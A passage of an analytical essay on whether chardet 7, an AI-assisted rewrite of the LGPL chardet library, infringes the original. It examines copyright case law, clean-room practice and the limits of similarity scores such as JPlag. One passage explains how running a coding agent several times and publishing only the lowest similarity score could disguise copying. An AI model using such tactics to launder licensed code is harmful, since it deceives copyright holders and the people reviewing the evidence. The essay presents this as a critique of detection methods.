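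The public interface is harder. chardet 7 keeps the class UniversalDetector, its functions feed, close and reset, and many of the parameters, because existing programs call them. *Altai* allows a court to filter out whatever compatibility with other programs requires. But *Altai* also directs the court to filter the original, and no outside program forced the people who wrote old chardet to call a function "feed". Compatibility constrained Blanchard in 2026 and not them. So he shouldn't count on this argument to dispose of the interface, although a handful of short names contains very little expression in any case. (In *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court left open whether copyright covers such interfaces and decided the case on fair use.)

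The outcome doesn't depend much on *Altai*'s narrow view of protection. Another appeals court had taken a broader view in *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), treating a program's overall purpose as its idea and every part not necessary for that purpose as expression. The *Altai* court thought this far too broad, because each subroutine contains its own ideas. Under *Whelan*, old chardet's probers and scoring system would clearly be expression, since a program can detect encodings without them. But a plaintiff would still have to show that they appear in chardet 7.

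### What remains to compare

That leaves the two overlaps that Blanchard found outside the interface, the counting of null bytes and the table of equivalent encodings.

UTF-16 normally uses two bytes per character, and in English text one of them is almost always null (zero). UTF-32 uses four, and three are null. A programmer detecting these encodings without a byte-order mark will almost inevitably count null bytes, so the idea and its expression merge. But if both programs used the same unusual thresholds, such as the percentage of null bytes and the minimum text length, Pilgrim could at least argue that someone had copied a choice. Blanchard doesn't report a comparison of the thresholds.

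Old chardet had two tables of equivalent encodings. It used ISO_WIN_MAP to replace the name of an ISO encoding with that of its Windows counterpart when the text contained bytes typical of Windows, and it applied LEGACY_MAP only if the user asked for it. The table below compares both, as they stood in the 5.x releases, with the corresponding table from a later 7.x release. Neither side of the comparison is the exact version involved when Claude read the old file on 27 February, so it shows only approximately what passed from the old code to the new.

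| Encoding detected | Old LEGACY_MAP | Old ISO_WIN_MAP | chardet 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Windows-1252 | – | Windows-1252 |
| ISO-8859-1 | Windows-1252 | Windows-1252 | Windows-1252 |
| ISO-8859-2 | – | Windows-1250 | Windows-1250 |
| ISO-8859-5 | – | Windows-1251 | Windows-1251 |
| ISO-8859-6 | – | Windows-1256 | Windows-1256 |
| ISO-8859-7 | – | Windows-1253 | Windows-1253 |
| ISO-8859-8 | – | Windows-1255 | Windows-1255 |
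| ISO-8859-9 | Windows-1254 | Windows-1254 | Windows-1254 |
| ISO-8859-11 | – | – | CP874 |
| ISO-8859-13 | – | Windows-1257 | Windows-1257 |
| TIS-620 | ISO-8859-11 | – | CP874 |
| EUC-KR | CP949 | – | CP949 |
| GB2312 | GB18030 | – | – |
| UTF-16LE | UTF-16 | – | – |

Ten of the twelve entries in chardet 7's table match one of the old tables, including all eight entries of ISO_WIN_MAP. Blanchard describes the table as a set of facts that any encoding library would need. He is plainly right about some entries. According to *python-webencodings*, a separate Python library, US-ASCII and ISO-8859-1 are both other names for Windows-1252 on the web, and a wiki page by WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, records that Firefox decodes ASCII text as Windows-1252.

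Other entries are only loosely factual. Comments in chardet 7's source file describe the Windows encodings as "supersets", meaning that they contain everything in the older encoding and more. This is true of Windows-1252, which puts printable characters where ISO-8859-1 has control codes. But Windows-1251 is not a superset of ISO-8859-5. The Russian capital А is byte B0 in ISO-8859-5 and C0 in Windows-1251, so a program that relied on the new name to decode ISO-8859-5 text would garble the Russian. Lawyers look for shared oddities like this one because two people working independently, each from the standards, would be less likely to produce the same one. It is some evidence that the pairs came from old chardet.

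That still doesn't make the table protected. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright can cover a collection of facts if someone selected or arranged them with a little creativity, but that the work of gathering them doesn't count. ISO_WIN_MAP matches each alphabet in the ISO-8859 series to the Windows encoding for the same alphabet. That rule is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, and anyone who adopts it will arrive at much the same list. The entries are in numerical order. LEGACY_MAP involved more judgment. According to a comment in the old file, its developers started from the WHATWG standard, changed the names to Python's and left out entries "that break tests". But that is a practical reason for leaving entries out, and chardet 7 doesn't keep that selection anyway, since it has only four of the seven entries in the same form.

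The same file in chardet 7 contains a longer table of 34 entries that converts Python's names for encodings into the names old chardet returned. Somebody chose the spellings of those names, which aren't facts about encodings. No standard explains why old chardet wrote "SHIFT_JIS" in capitals but "Johab" and "MacCyrillic" in mixed case. Chardet 7 copies the spellings so that a program that checks for "SHIFT_JIS" continues to work. The names raise the same question as the interface, on a smaller scale. Each is far too short for copyright, and their arrangement only records what the old program did.

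The era assignments appear to be Blanchard's own to reuse. The frequency tables and language models would have given Pilgrim a much better basis for a claim, because they made up most of old chardet and whoever built them had to choose which texts to use and which characters to include. However, chardet 7 uses its own models instead.

Even if a judge found something protected in the compatibility layer, Blanchard could still rely on *Altai*, where the court excused a few parameter lists and macros because they contributed little to the program as a whole. The court warned judges not to miss a part that is small but vital. But a table of a dozen names, a threshold of 0.20 and some default values contribute little to old chardet, which could detect nearly everything without them.

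On the published evidence, chardet 7 is probably not a derivative work under US law. Claude very likely copied some of the material that chardet 7 shares with the original, but almost all of that material is either unprotected by copyright or something Blanchard can reuse.

### Could it still be a translation?

Matching text and tables in this way might not show that chardet 7 is a derivative work if it is a translation, like the Lisp version that Corbet imagined. He adds that anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a program in a different style, and that a similarity-detection tool will then classify the result as entirely new.

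The answer depends on what a translation keeps. The Ninth Circuit explained that a translation "incorporates the original expression of the novel in a new language". The scenes, dialogue and order of events all remain, down to individual paragraphs. A Lisp translation of chardet would likewise have the same probers as the Python version, with the same states and tables, and its parts would call each other in the same order. Someone who knew both languages could match the two versions function by function. Pilgrim's own port of the Mozilla code is this kind of translation.

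It is hard to do the same with chardet 7. Old chardet's prober for Shift_JIS, a Japanese encoding, has a hand-written state machine and a table of Japanese character frequencies. In chardet 7, Python's decoder checks whether the bytes are valid, and general-purpose code then examines byte pairs, so no single part corresponds to the prober. Old chardet used three cooperating probers for Hebrew, while chardet 7 has no special system for it and resolves close cases with a general method based on the bytes that distinguish two encodings. Claude also could not have converted the old single-byte language models into the new ones, because the old tables record only which of four categories a pair of letters belongs to, which is too little information to recover detailed byte-pair frequencies.

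Chardet 7's smaller size is weaker evidence that it isn't a derivative work. Excluding the generated language models, 6.0.0 had about 10,600 lines of Python and 7.0.0 has about 4,000. But an abridgment is also shorter than the original, and Congress listed abridgments as derivative works. The difference in length would matter only because of what caused it, such as Blanchard's decision to replace the state machines with Python's decoder.

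Pilgrim could also argue from the words "recast, transformed, or adapted" that Blanchard transformed an old design into a new one. This has some merit as a description of how software develops, since Blanchard knew what was wrong with old chardet and wrote requirements that would avoid it. But the Ninth Circuit requires that a derivative work retain some of the original's protected expression. A programmer who studies a slow program, works out why it is slow and builds a different one can learn from the original without keeping any of its expression.

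The Duke Nukem case is the best precedent for a broader claim, because the work in that case infringed through its story even though its files contained no artwork from the game. A claimant would have to find something in chardet that corresponds to a story. The nearest equivalent is the way its parts work together to identify an encoding, but much of that is a method or process, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright protection. Nearly every structural decision in a library like chardet is meant to make detection faster or more accurate, so copyright protects less of it than it would of a novel or game, where much of the invention serves no practical purpose.

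After *Rimini*, compatibility alone can't turn a program into a derivative work, so Pilgrim can't rely only on chardet 7 being a drop-in replacement with the same imports and function signatures. Identical behavior wouldn't prove that the new library embodies the same expression either, because behavior is function, and two programs can do the same thing by entirely different means. Only the interface is the same by design. The two versions must give different answers on some inputs, because according to the chardet release notes, 7.0.0 correctly identifies 2.3 percentage points more of the test files than 6.0.0.

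### What Fontana and Meeker rely on

Richard Fontana's view of the case, which Willison (2026) reprinted on 27 March, rests largely on the burden of proof. A court would also put that burden on Pilgrim, who would have to identify the old expression in the new code. Fontana said he saw no basis "currently", so his view could change if someone found such material. The study that bkuhn announced for the Software Freedom Conservancy might find some.

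Meeker, who leans the same way on copyright, separates that question from the others that angered people. She regards the project's name as a matter for trademark law and the move from MIT to 0BSD as irrelevant to infringement. She also suggests that an AI can serve as a neutral actor between the person who writes the specification and the resulting code. This fits chardet poorly because Claude had read some of the old code. But her conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the author's neutrality doesn't matter if the finished program contains no protected expression.

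### What could change the result

Discussion of the compatibility code has so far focused on names and tables, which are easy to compare but hard to protect under copyright. Pilgrim would have a better claim if the new functions followed the same unusual series of conditions as the old ones, or repeated a bug unrelated to compatibility. His claim would be stronger still if the copied logic was his own work and not Blanchard's.

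The models are also worth checking, because chardet 7 stores them as binary files, while JPlag and the other tools Blanchard used compare source code. If part of this data came from old chardet's tables and not from CulturaX, the new library would contain some of the most laborious, and perhaps most original, work in the old one. Nothing published so far suggests that it did, and Blanchard's history of the project includes the work of training the models. A programmer could test this by retraining them.

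A court could also take a wider view of structure than the *Altai* court did and, for example, treat the order of the opening checks as protected organization, especially if other detectors use a different order. Even then, the claim would cover only three short steps out of twelve, all with good technical reasons, and Pilgrim would need to show that the order came from him and not from Netscape.

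If a court ruled against one small part of chardet 7, the LGPL wouldn't necessarily apply permanently, because Blanchard could replace that part, as Altai did with the code copied from ADAPTER. Altai had to pay damages for the version that contained the copied code, but it went on selling the rewritten version.

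## What similarity scores can and cannot prove

In his first reply to Pilgrim, quoted by Willison, Blanchard acknowledged that he had no clean room to point to but said he could show the new code's independence "through direct measurement rather than process guarantees alone". He measured similarity, the share of two programs that a plagiarism detector finds in common. He reported a maximum of 1.29% between 7.0.0 and the previous release, and 1.30% in the fuller results he published later. Meeker reads a figure this low as suggesting that nothing protectable survived. Whether she is right depends on what the detector counts and how often programs derived from others score just as low.

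### How JPlag compares two programs

Blanchard's main tool was JPlag, which university researchers developed to catch students handing in each other's work. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes how it works. JPlag first turns each program into a string of tokens, each standing for a structural element such as the start of a loop, an assignment or a function call. It drops spacing, comments and the names of variables and functions, because a cheat can change those in minutes. In the paper's Java example, the line "int count = 0;" becomes two tokens, one for defining a variable and one for assigning a value to it, and the line "int total = 5;" would produce the same two.

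JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, marks it as matched, and repeats the search with the remaining tokens until no common run reaches a minimum length. Moving a function to another place therefore doesn't hide it. The minimum, 12 tokens by default for Python, excludes short coincidental matches, such as the few assignments in a row that almost any two programs share. JPlag's developers warn that a lower minimum makes the tool more sensitive but may produce more false matches. The minimum is also JPlag's main weakness. If two programs agreed on ten of every eleven tokens, but the eleventh always differed, JPlag would report a similarity of zero.

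If *m* is the number of matched tokens and |*A*| and |*B*| are the lengths of the two programs, JPlag's two usual scores are:

average = 2*m* / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

maximum = *m* / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

The maximum is the matched share of the smaller program. JPlag's help page *Match ranking* recommends it for programs of very different sizes, such as when someone has padded a copy with dead code. The same page defines the average as the plain mean of the two programs' matched shares, but Blanchard's results fit only the formula above, from the 2002 paper.

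### The chardet scores

JPlag found three matching runs between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, of 18, 15 and 14 tokens, or 47 in total. If those 47 tokens are 1.30% of the smaller program, 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens (47 / 0.0130). The average similarity was 0.04%, so the two programs together have about 235,000 tokens (2 × 47 / 0.0004), nearly all of them in 6.0.0. A plain mean of the two programs' matching shares would be about 0.66%.

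Version 6.0.0 is this large because of its language models. Scripts generated about 282,800 of its roughly 293,000 lines. That size makes the average useless for judging 7.0.0, because even if Blanchard had copied every token of 7.0.0 from 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3% (2 × 3,600 / 235,000).

The previous release also had a low average similarity score, even though it kept the old detection code. Between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, the average was 3.30% and the maximum was 80.05%. Blanchard attributes the low average to the training infrastructure he had added, and describes 6.0.0 as "still a derivative, still LGPL". A low average, even 0.04%, therefore doesn't prove independence on its own.

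Versions 1.0 and 7.0.0 are closer in size, so their average and maximum scores are closer too. They share one run of 15 tokens. The maximum of 0.65% implies that version 1.0 has about 2,300 tokens. The formula then gives an average of 0.51% (2 × 15 / 5,900), which matches the reported 0.50% within rounding.

The 1.30% is therefore the figure to discuss, and Blanchard printed the matching code behind it, none of which is worth protecting. The 18-token match pairs two blocks of import statements. The new file imports parts of chardet 7's pipeline and the old one imports language models for Polish and Portuguese, but the blocks match because JPlag ignores the names. The 15-token match is the code that reads command-line arguments, which both programs do with the same standard Python module. The 14-token match pairs a list of language codes such as "en" and "fr" in the new code with a series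 of variables that the old UTF-16 prober sets to false.

The table of equivalent encodings isn't among the matches, although Claude had read one of the old tables in full and probably took some entries from it. JPlag is poorly suited to finding copied tables because it records structure and discards most values, and a table is almost entirely values. Version 1.0 has 7,188 lines but only about 2,300 tokens, which suggests that its long frequency tables add very little to the count. Someone could have copied those tables, which represent a great deal of work, into a new program without raising the JPlag score much.

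Comments don't count toward similarity scores either. Rimpf (2025), in *Incorporation of Text Content Similarity into Token-Based Source Code Plagiarism Detection*, proposes including them because students who probably copied from each other often had similar comments. Comments are also among the more expressive parts of a program, so a copyright lawyer would want to compare them.

### What Copydetect and git blame add

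Blanchard also used Copydetect, which compares programs file by file. It computes a numerical fingerprint for each short, overlapping run of tokens, keeps a selection of these fingerprints, and counts how many of them two files share. MOSS, a detector that many universities use, works the same way.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.1 and 2.3.0 | 94.82% | 95.75% | 98.30% |
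| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The highest Copydetect score for any file in 7.0.0 is 59%, for \_\_main\_\_.py, a three-line starter that most Python packages have in much the same form. The old languages.py is next at 25%, which Blanchard attributes to common ways of declaring data and to the names of encodings. The old universaldetector.py and utf1632prober.py each score 10% against the new detector.py. Some of that overlap is the interface he kept on purpose and routine code for setting up a class. The rest includes the counting of null bytes and the table of equivalent encodings, which JPlag had missed. But Copydetect found nothing in common between 1.0 and 7.0.0, where JPlag had found 15 tokens,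 because it was set to ignore matches shorter than 25 tokens.

The drop between 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 helps in judging the other scores. Blanchard says that release standardized names, added the language to the results and introduced Turkish detection. Although this was ordinary maintenance and the result was still plainly a modified version of Pilgrim's library, JPlag's average fell from about 95% to 37%. JPlag ignores names, so edits other than renaming must have broken up the matching runs. Copydetect gave the same two versions 72%. If routine work by people who weren't hiding anything can lower a score this much, a deliberate redesign can lower it much further.

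The third check was git's "blame" command. It attributes 1,207 lines of 6.0.0 to Pilgrim but none of 7.0.0, even with an option that makes git search for lines copied or moved from other files. This is decent evidence that no sizable block of Pilgrim's text survives word for word. But git can trace copies only through the history it searches, and the rewrite began in a separate, empty repository. Blanchard doesn't say whether he had joined the two histories before he ran the command.

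The command attributes all 3,931 lines of 7.0.0 to Blanchard. But Blanchard told Pilgrim, in a reply that Corbet quotes, "I did not write the code by hand". If the command attributes code that Claude wrote to Blanchard, it would also attribute to him any code that Claude had paraphrased from Pilgrim.

### Rewrites made with the original at hand

The chardet figures alone can't show how often a derived program scores this low. To test this, Moumoula and colleagues had coding agents rewrite six popular copyleft Python projects in August and September 2026, with the original in their workspace. The projects included a face-swapping tool, a speech generator and a program for setting up private networks. An operator opened a copy of each project, pasted in a fixed request to rewrite it, and then told the agent to repair the result until it passed tests comparing its output with the original's.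 The operator otherwise typed only "Continue", and never asked the agent to get around a license or hide any copying.

The researchers produced 69 rewrites, including 15 of the face-swapping tool. Five agents each rewrote that tool three times, with a different prompt each time. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with the same file layout, 51% when it required a different programming style within the same modules, and 22% when it required the agent to redesign the program from scratch. All 15 rewrites passed the tests after repairs, and the initial rewriting took a median of 18 minutes.

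The 2002 evaluation of JPlag tested it against much weaker disguises than an AI agent can produce. Volunteers disguised short student programs by hand, most of them in 7 to 40 minutes, and JPlag reliably detected over 90% of 77 plagiarized programs. An agent can now restructure a program of several thousand lines in about the same time.

Three agents produced the other 54 rewrites, each receiving the ground-up prompt three times for each of the six projects. The median similarity was 12.6%. Forty-two rewrites scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Six of the 54 scored below 5%. These scores are JPlag averages. The researchers describe them as plain means of the two directions, but one rewrite has an average of 20.2% and a maximum of 44.5%, which is possible only with the formula that allows for size. If the scores were maximums instead, 35 rewrites would fall below 25%.

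The scores also varied widely between runs with identical instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the private-network program three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Across all 54 rewrites, differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance, particular combinations of agent and project for about a quarter, the project alone for 14%, and the agent alone for almost nothing. In 7 of the 18 combinations, repeated runs scored both above and below 25%.

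Someone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent several times and publish only the lowest score. Three attempts were enough to get below 25% in every combination, and readers of the published score couldn't tell that there had been other attempts. This is unlikely to have happened with chardet, because Blanchard's transcripts appear to record a single rewrite over five days. But a maintainer who offers only a score as evidence should say how many versions the agent produced.

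Moumoula and colleagues then looked for traces of the original that might remain after the wording changed. They listed the outside libraries that each original imports, along with a "fingerprint" of distinctive strings, numbers, settings and function names. On average, the rewrites kept 54% of the imports and 48% of the fingerprint. Unrelated projects contained 10% and 13% of the same items, so at first these looked like good evidence of a rewrite's origin.

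But one of the researchers had also written a new version of each project from a description of what it does, without copying from the original. These controls contained 54% of the original's imports too. They also contained 50% of a larger set of individual facts, slightly more than the rewrites' 45%. Neither measure separated the rewrites from the controls better than chance. A face-swapping tool needs the same image-processing libraries whoever writes it. US courts remove such elements before they compare two programs, for much the same reason.

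The names of encodings and other facts that chardet 7 shares with the original would turn up in any encoding detector, so they are poor evidence of copying, which helps Blanchard. Oddities such as replacing ISO-8859-5 with Windows-1251 are better evidence.

### How far the experiment applies to chardet

The agents in the study had access to the whole original and edited it in place. Blanchard started with an empty repository and his own design, and Claude read five of the old files. The study therefore doesn't show how likely his process was to produce a derivative work. It also mostly covers applications that call machine-learning libraries, and the researchers name chardet as an example of a project whose value lies more in its own algorithms.

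The controls are the weakest part of the study. Each project has only one, and the person who wrote them had read the originals and expanded the controls after seeing the first results. The researchers also accepted a control only if it scored 0% on JPlag, so the controls can't show how similar two independently written programs for the same task usually are, which is what one would want to know about chardet. Some of the high scores are also unreliable because agents occasionally left old files in the new version, which partly explains one rewrite's score of 80.4%.

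Some of the models were also fairly small. The only Claude model was Haiku 4.5, while Blanchard appears to have used the larger Opus 4.6. A stronger model could probably move away from the original more easily. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and a procedure closer to a clean room. An agent first described the behavior of each part of a program and wrote tests for it. The researchers then hid the source, and the agent built a new program from the descriptions, sometimes in another programming language.

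One study used rewrites of 282 projects to test whether a range of detectors could tell them from independent programs in the same field. The best detector that could handle all the material scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranked the true source first among 20 candidates 22% of the time. In only about 1% of cases, the source both ranked first and was more similar to the rewrite than the independent programs used for comparison. JPlag wasn't among the detectors, so these results don't measure its accuracy, but they make it unlikely that Blanchard could have settled the matter by choosing a more sophisticated tool.

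### What a low score is worth

A high similarity score is stronger evidence of copying than a low score is of independent work. In the study by Moumoula and colleagues, rewrites of different projects scored at most 10.5% against each other. A score of 60% or 80% over thousands of tokens is far above that, and copying is usually the best explanation. A low score has several common explanations, including a rewrite made with the original open on the screen.

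In the same experiment, 22 of the 54 ground-up rewrites (41%) scored 10.5% or less against their own original. Even if independent programs always scored that low, such a score would be only about two and a half times as likely for an independent program as for one of these rewrites (1 / 0.41). A low score is therefore slight evidence of independence, but far from proof.

Chardet 7's maximum JPlag similarity of 1.30% is below that of all 54 rewrites in the study, since their lowest average was 1.8% and JPlag's maximum can't be lower than its average. Moumoula and colleagues say the figure is compatible with both an independent program and a rewrite made from the original, which is true, but they could have given Blanchard some credit for it. Claude probably didn't work through the old library file by file as these agents did, and the log of what it read is much stronger evidence of that than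 the similarity score.

The JPlag result also rules out some simple kinds of copying. If Claude had copied a long function and changed only its name and variables, JPlag would almost certainly have found it. It would be less likely to find a function whose steps Claude had reordered, split up or expressed in different constructs. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also reproduce the logic of code from their training data in different wording, and text comparisons miss most of those cases.

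Researchers have improved JPlag's defenses, but mainly against cruder tricks. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested two of these improvements on student programs. The improvements widened the gap between copies and unrelated work by up to 99.65 percentage points when the copies were padded with useless statements, but by at most 19 points when an AI had disguised them. They also reject fixed cutoffs, because typical scores differ between sets of programs, and leave the final judgment to a person who reads the code. So neither computer science nor copyright law has a percentage below which a program counts as independent.

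### How the code was made and what it contains

Moumoula and colleagues found in their experiment that only the session records showed that the agents had the original. They advise maintainers to keep the prompts, logs and workspace contents, which they consider more valuable than any measurement of the finished code. The chardet case supports this advice, because the transcripts recorded that Claude had read universaldetector.py, which could not be inferred from the JPlag results.

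In court, though, such transcripts would mainly help prove that Claude used the old code. Pilgrim would still have to show that protected expression from it remains in the new code, and the 1.30% similarity score alone isn't enough for Blanchard to prove that none does.

The percentage is poor evidence about protected expression because JPlag gives every token the same weight. If the 47 matching tokens had been an original and important piece of Pilgrim's detection logic, the score would still have been 1.30%, and Pilgrim might have had a case. The content of the matches is better evidence for Blanchard. He read them and found imports, command-line setup and a false match, and anyone can check this by reading the same tokens.

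A manual comparison would therefore be the most useful, starting with the compatibility code, which Claude wrote with the old file in its context. Blanchard's description of the two architectures is evidence of this kind, and it supports his case much better than the similarity score does.

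## Clean-room rewriting and a maintainer who knows the old code

If someone compares the two libraries by hand and finds a matching passage, its significance will depend on whether it was copied. Copyright forbids copying, so a programmer who has never seen an earlier program and happens to write the same code doesn't infringe. Lawyers call this defense independent creation, and a clean room is a way to prove it. Blanchard didn't use a clean room, and he probably knew old chardet better than anyone.

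### How a clean room works

Clean-room rewriting divides the work between people who know the original program and people who don't. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide from a legal research institute, describes the usual procedure. A "dirty team" studies the original and writes a functional specification, which describes what the new program must do but not how the old one does it. A monitor, who may be a lawyer or an engineer, reads the specification and sends it back if it reveals too much. A "clean team" that has had no contact with the original then writes the new program from the specification.

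The clean team will have questions, and the answers can easily leak parts of the original, so both can go through the monitor too. According to Hoviblog (2008), the dirty team can respond with a further specification or a test, neither of which should reveal how the original was written. Both teams log the material they use and sign statements that they will follow the rules. The Sedona guide mainly covers trade secrets, where merely using the information may be unlawful. In a copyright case, the dirty team may pass on any idea or method, and the monitor only has to block the original's expression.

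The best-known clean rooms produced versions of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC and lets software use its hardware. IBM had printed the source code of its BIOS in a technical manual, so anyone who had read the manual could be accused of copying. Willison and Blanchard both cite Compaq's 1982 version. Compaq announced its first computer that November, but Columbia Data Products had released an IBM-compatible machine in June, also with a clean-room BIOS. Phoenix Technologies followed in 1984 with a BIOS that it licensed to other manufacturers. Its engineers read IBM's listings and wrote specifications for a single programmer, who had not seen IBM's code and had never worked with Intel processors. Phoenix recorded the exchanges between the engineers and the programmer. It also bought $2 million of insurance against copyright suits to reassure its customers.

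No court seems to have ruled on any of the clean-room BIOS clones, although Blanchard writes that the clones "have been upheld". IBM pursued companies such as Eagle and Corona, which settled and rewrote their code. The clones suggest that a careful procedure can deter a lawsuit, but they aren't precedents.

### NEC v. Intel

The Japanese company NEC was the first to have an American court accept a clean-room version as evidence, although it hadn't used one to make its product. In 1984 NEC launched the V20 and V30, processors that could replace Intel's 8088 and 8086. Its dispute with Intel was about microcode, the program inside a processor that carries out each instruction as a series of smaller steps. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) recounts that Hiroaki Kaneko, an NEC engineer who worked on the new microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. Both versions dealt with a hardware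 bug in the same way. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel also pointed to similar errors in the two programs.

After a first trial in the summer of 1986, NEC's lawyers feared they would lose and arranged for replacement microcode. They gave the job to Gary Davidian, who had written microcode for another company's minicomputers and had never seen Intel's. One engineer wrote a specification of the hardware, and a "firewall" kept Intel's code away from Davidian. He worked at home with the specification, a software emulator of the chip and a set of tests, and sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. He finished in 15 days, though he had six months to do the work.

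Parts of Davidian's clean-room code closely resembled Intel's. NEC had wanted the code as a fallback product, but the resemblance was more useful in court. Davidian couldn't have copied Intel's microcode, so the hardware and the instruction set had probably dictated the similar routines. The same explanation could then cover the similarities in Kaneko's version. Tech Monitor reported that at the second trial NEC called the clean-room code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

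Judge William Gray ruled for NEC in February 1989 and called Davidian's microcode "compelling evidence". He also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright by letting licensees sell chips without a copyright notice, so NEC would have won anyway. Kaneko had studied Intel's code closely, and NEC won with the microcode he had worked on. Tech Monitor therefore went too far in concluding, in its report of the ruling, that makers of compatible chips would probably have to show that their engineers had no access to the original code.

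Blanchard could try the same thing. He could hire a programmer who has never seen chardet, give them the public documentation and a set of tests, and ask them to write the compatibility code and the opening stages of a detector. If the programmer also checked for UTF-16 before escape sequences and replaced ISO-8859-5 with Windows-1251, Pilgrim would struggle to argue that those choices show copying. Different choices would help Pilgrim somewhat, though one programmer's choices can't show what every other programmer would do. A second session with Claude would be a poor substitute because Claude learned about chardet in training.

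### What a defendant without a clean room has to show

Neither US copyright law nor the LGPL requires a clean room. The Sedona Conference says that even in trade secret cases the law generally doesn't require one, and that following every recommendation in its guide wouldn't guarantee an effective clean room.

A clean room provides evidence that similarities between two programs did not come from copying. If Phoenix's programmer had written a routine identical to IBM's, Phoenix could have shown that he had no access to IBM's code. Fenwick's *Intellectual Property Bulletin Spring 2008* (2008) explains that courts presume copying when the defendant had access and the programs are similar enough. The defendant can answer with drafts, commits and other records that show where the code came from. Failing that, the defendant can concede some copying and argue that none of the copied material is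 protected.

Blanchard needs the first answer for most of the detection engine. He needs the second, or his own authorship, for whatever came from the five old files. Altai also won on its rewrite because of what the new code contained. Connectix, whose engineers had disassembled Sony's BIOS directly, won on fair use.

*Nordstrom Consulting v. M&S Technologies*, a 2008 decision by a federal court in Illinois, bears directly on Pilgrim's complaint about exposure. M&S had licensed Nordstrom's software and later had developers write a new program in what it said was a clean room. According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Nordstrom Consulting, Inc. v. M&S Techs., Inc* (2008), M&S won on the new program without a trial because Nordstrom's company offered no evidence or expert testimony to refute that account. The plaintiffs had also argued that people who knew the old source code had contaminated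 the clean room. In a passage that the Sedona Conference quotes, the judge answered that even if the developers had access, the plaintiffs "would still need to prove that the new software is substantially similar".

Not using a clean room can still hurt a defendant, and so can using a contaminated one. In a 2020 Florida trade secret case cited in the Sedona guide, the court let the plaintiffs' expert point out that the defendant had failed to use this accepted method. In another case, the chipmaker UPI Semiconductor hired outside firms to design new products after accusations of misconduct, but a federal appeals court found this insufficient because there was evidence of contamination.

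Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, calls a clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation". In his view, a programmer may read the original source as long as they use it only to learn the program's ideas and behavior. That is a fair summary of US law, but other people can't easily check whether a programmer who has read the source for years took only its ideas and behavior, and the programmer may not know either.

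### Copying without knowing it

The standard case on subconscious copying is *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), about George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" and the Chiffons' 1963 hit "He's So Fine". Both songs repeat one short musical phrase four times and then repeat a second one, with the same small ornament in the same place. The judge thought neither phrase was new but the pattern of repetitions was highly unusual. He did not believe Harrison had copied on purpose, but Harrison had heard the earlier song, and the judge concluded that he had drawn on it subconsciously. The judge held that this was still infringement, and an appeals court agreed in 1983.

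If a musician can infringe a song without realizing he remembers it, a programmer can do the same with code he maintained for twelve years. Kladaric counts nearly seven hundred commits to chardet by Blanchard in *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, against forty-eight by the next most active contributor. Blanchard's good faith would therefore be no defense to infringement, though his openness makes it easy to believe he acted in good faith.

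Because Claude wrote the code, Blanchard's habits probably had little effect on details such as loop structure and variable names. They could more easily have influenced the design, because he specified the architecture. If he remembered the order of old chardet's opening checks and listed them that way in the design document, Claude would have reproduced that order without opening any of the old files. The design document and its history are public, so a reader can check when the order first appeared and whether any reason was given for it.

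Pilgrim can rely less on *Bright Tunes* for the rest of the library. The judge inferred subconscious copying from a distinctive pattern that anyone could hear in both songs. A plaintiff must still show that kind of similarity, however well the defendant knew the original. chardet 7's pipeline and scoring method have no counterpart in the old library, so Blanchard can't have reproduced them from memory of it.

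### Whether more access means less similarity is enough

Blanchard's "ample exposure" to the original code, as Pilgrim put it, would once have helped Pilgrim more in the Ninth Circuit. For decades that court applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which a plaintiff who proved a high degree of access could win by showing less similarity. Few defendants could have had more access than Blanchard, so Pilgrim might have argued that even small overlaps were enough.

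The court abandoned the inverse ratio rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). A trust for the late guitarist of the band Spirit claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied the opening of his instrumental piece "Taurus". The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two works were not substantially similar, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It called the rule illogical because a work that shares nothing with the original doesn't infringe it, however much access its creator had. The court also noted that almost everything is now available online, so the rule would have favored the owners of the most popular works. It would have especially helped the owners of a library like chardet, which has 130 million downloads a month.

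The Second Circuit, which later decided *Altai*, had rejected the same rule in 1961. Both courts still treat access as evidence of copying, but it doesn't reduce the amount of protected expression a plaintiff has to find.

### What a maintainer may take along

A long-serving maintainer knows many things about a program that copyright doesn't cover. Blanchard knew, for example, why old chardet had become so slow. Version 5.2.0 processed 55 files per second and got 65% of his test set right. Version 6.0.0 raised accuracy to 88% by adding models for 38 languages, but its speed fell to 11 files per second because each new language added probers that ran on every byte. He learned from this that he needed a design in which extra languages slowed the program less, and he was free to use that lesson.

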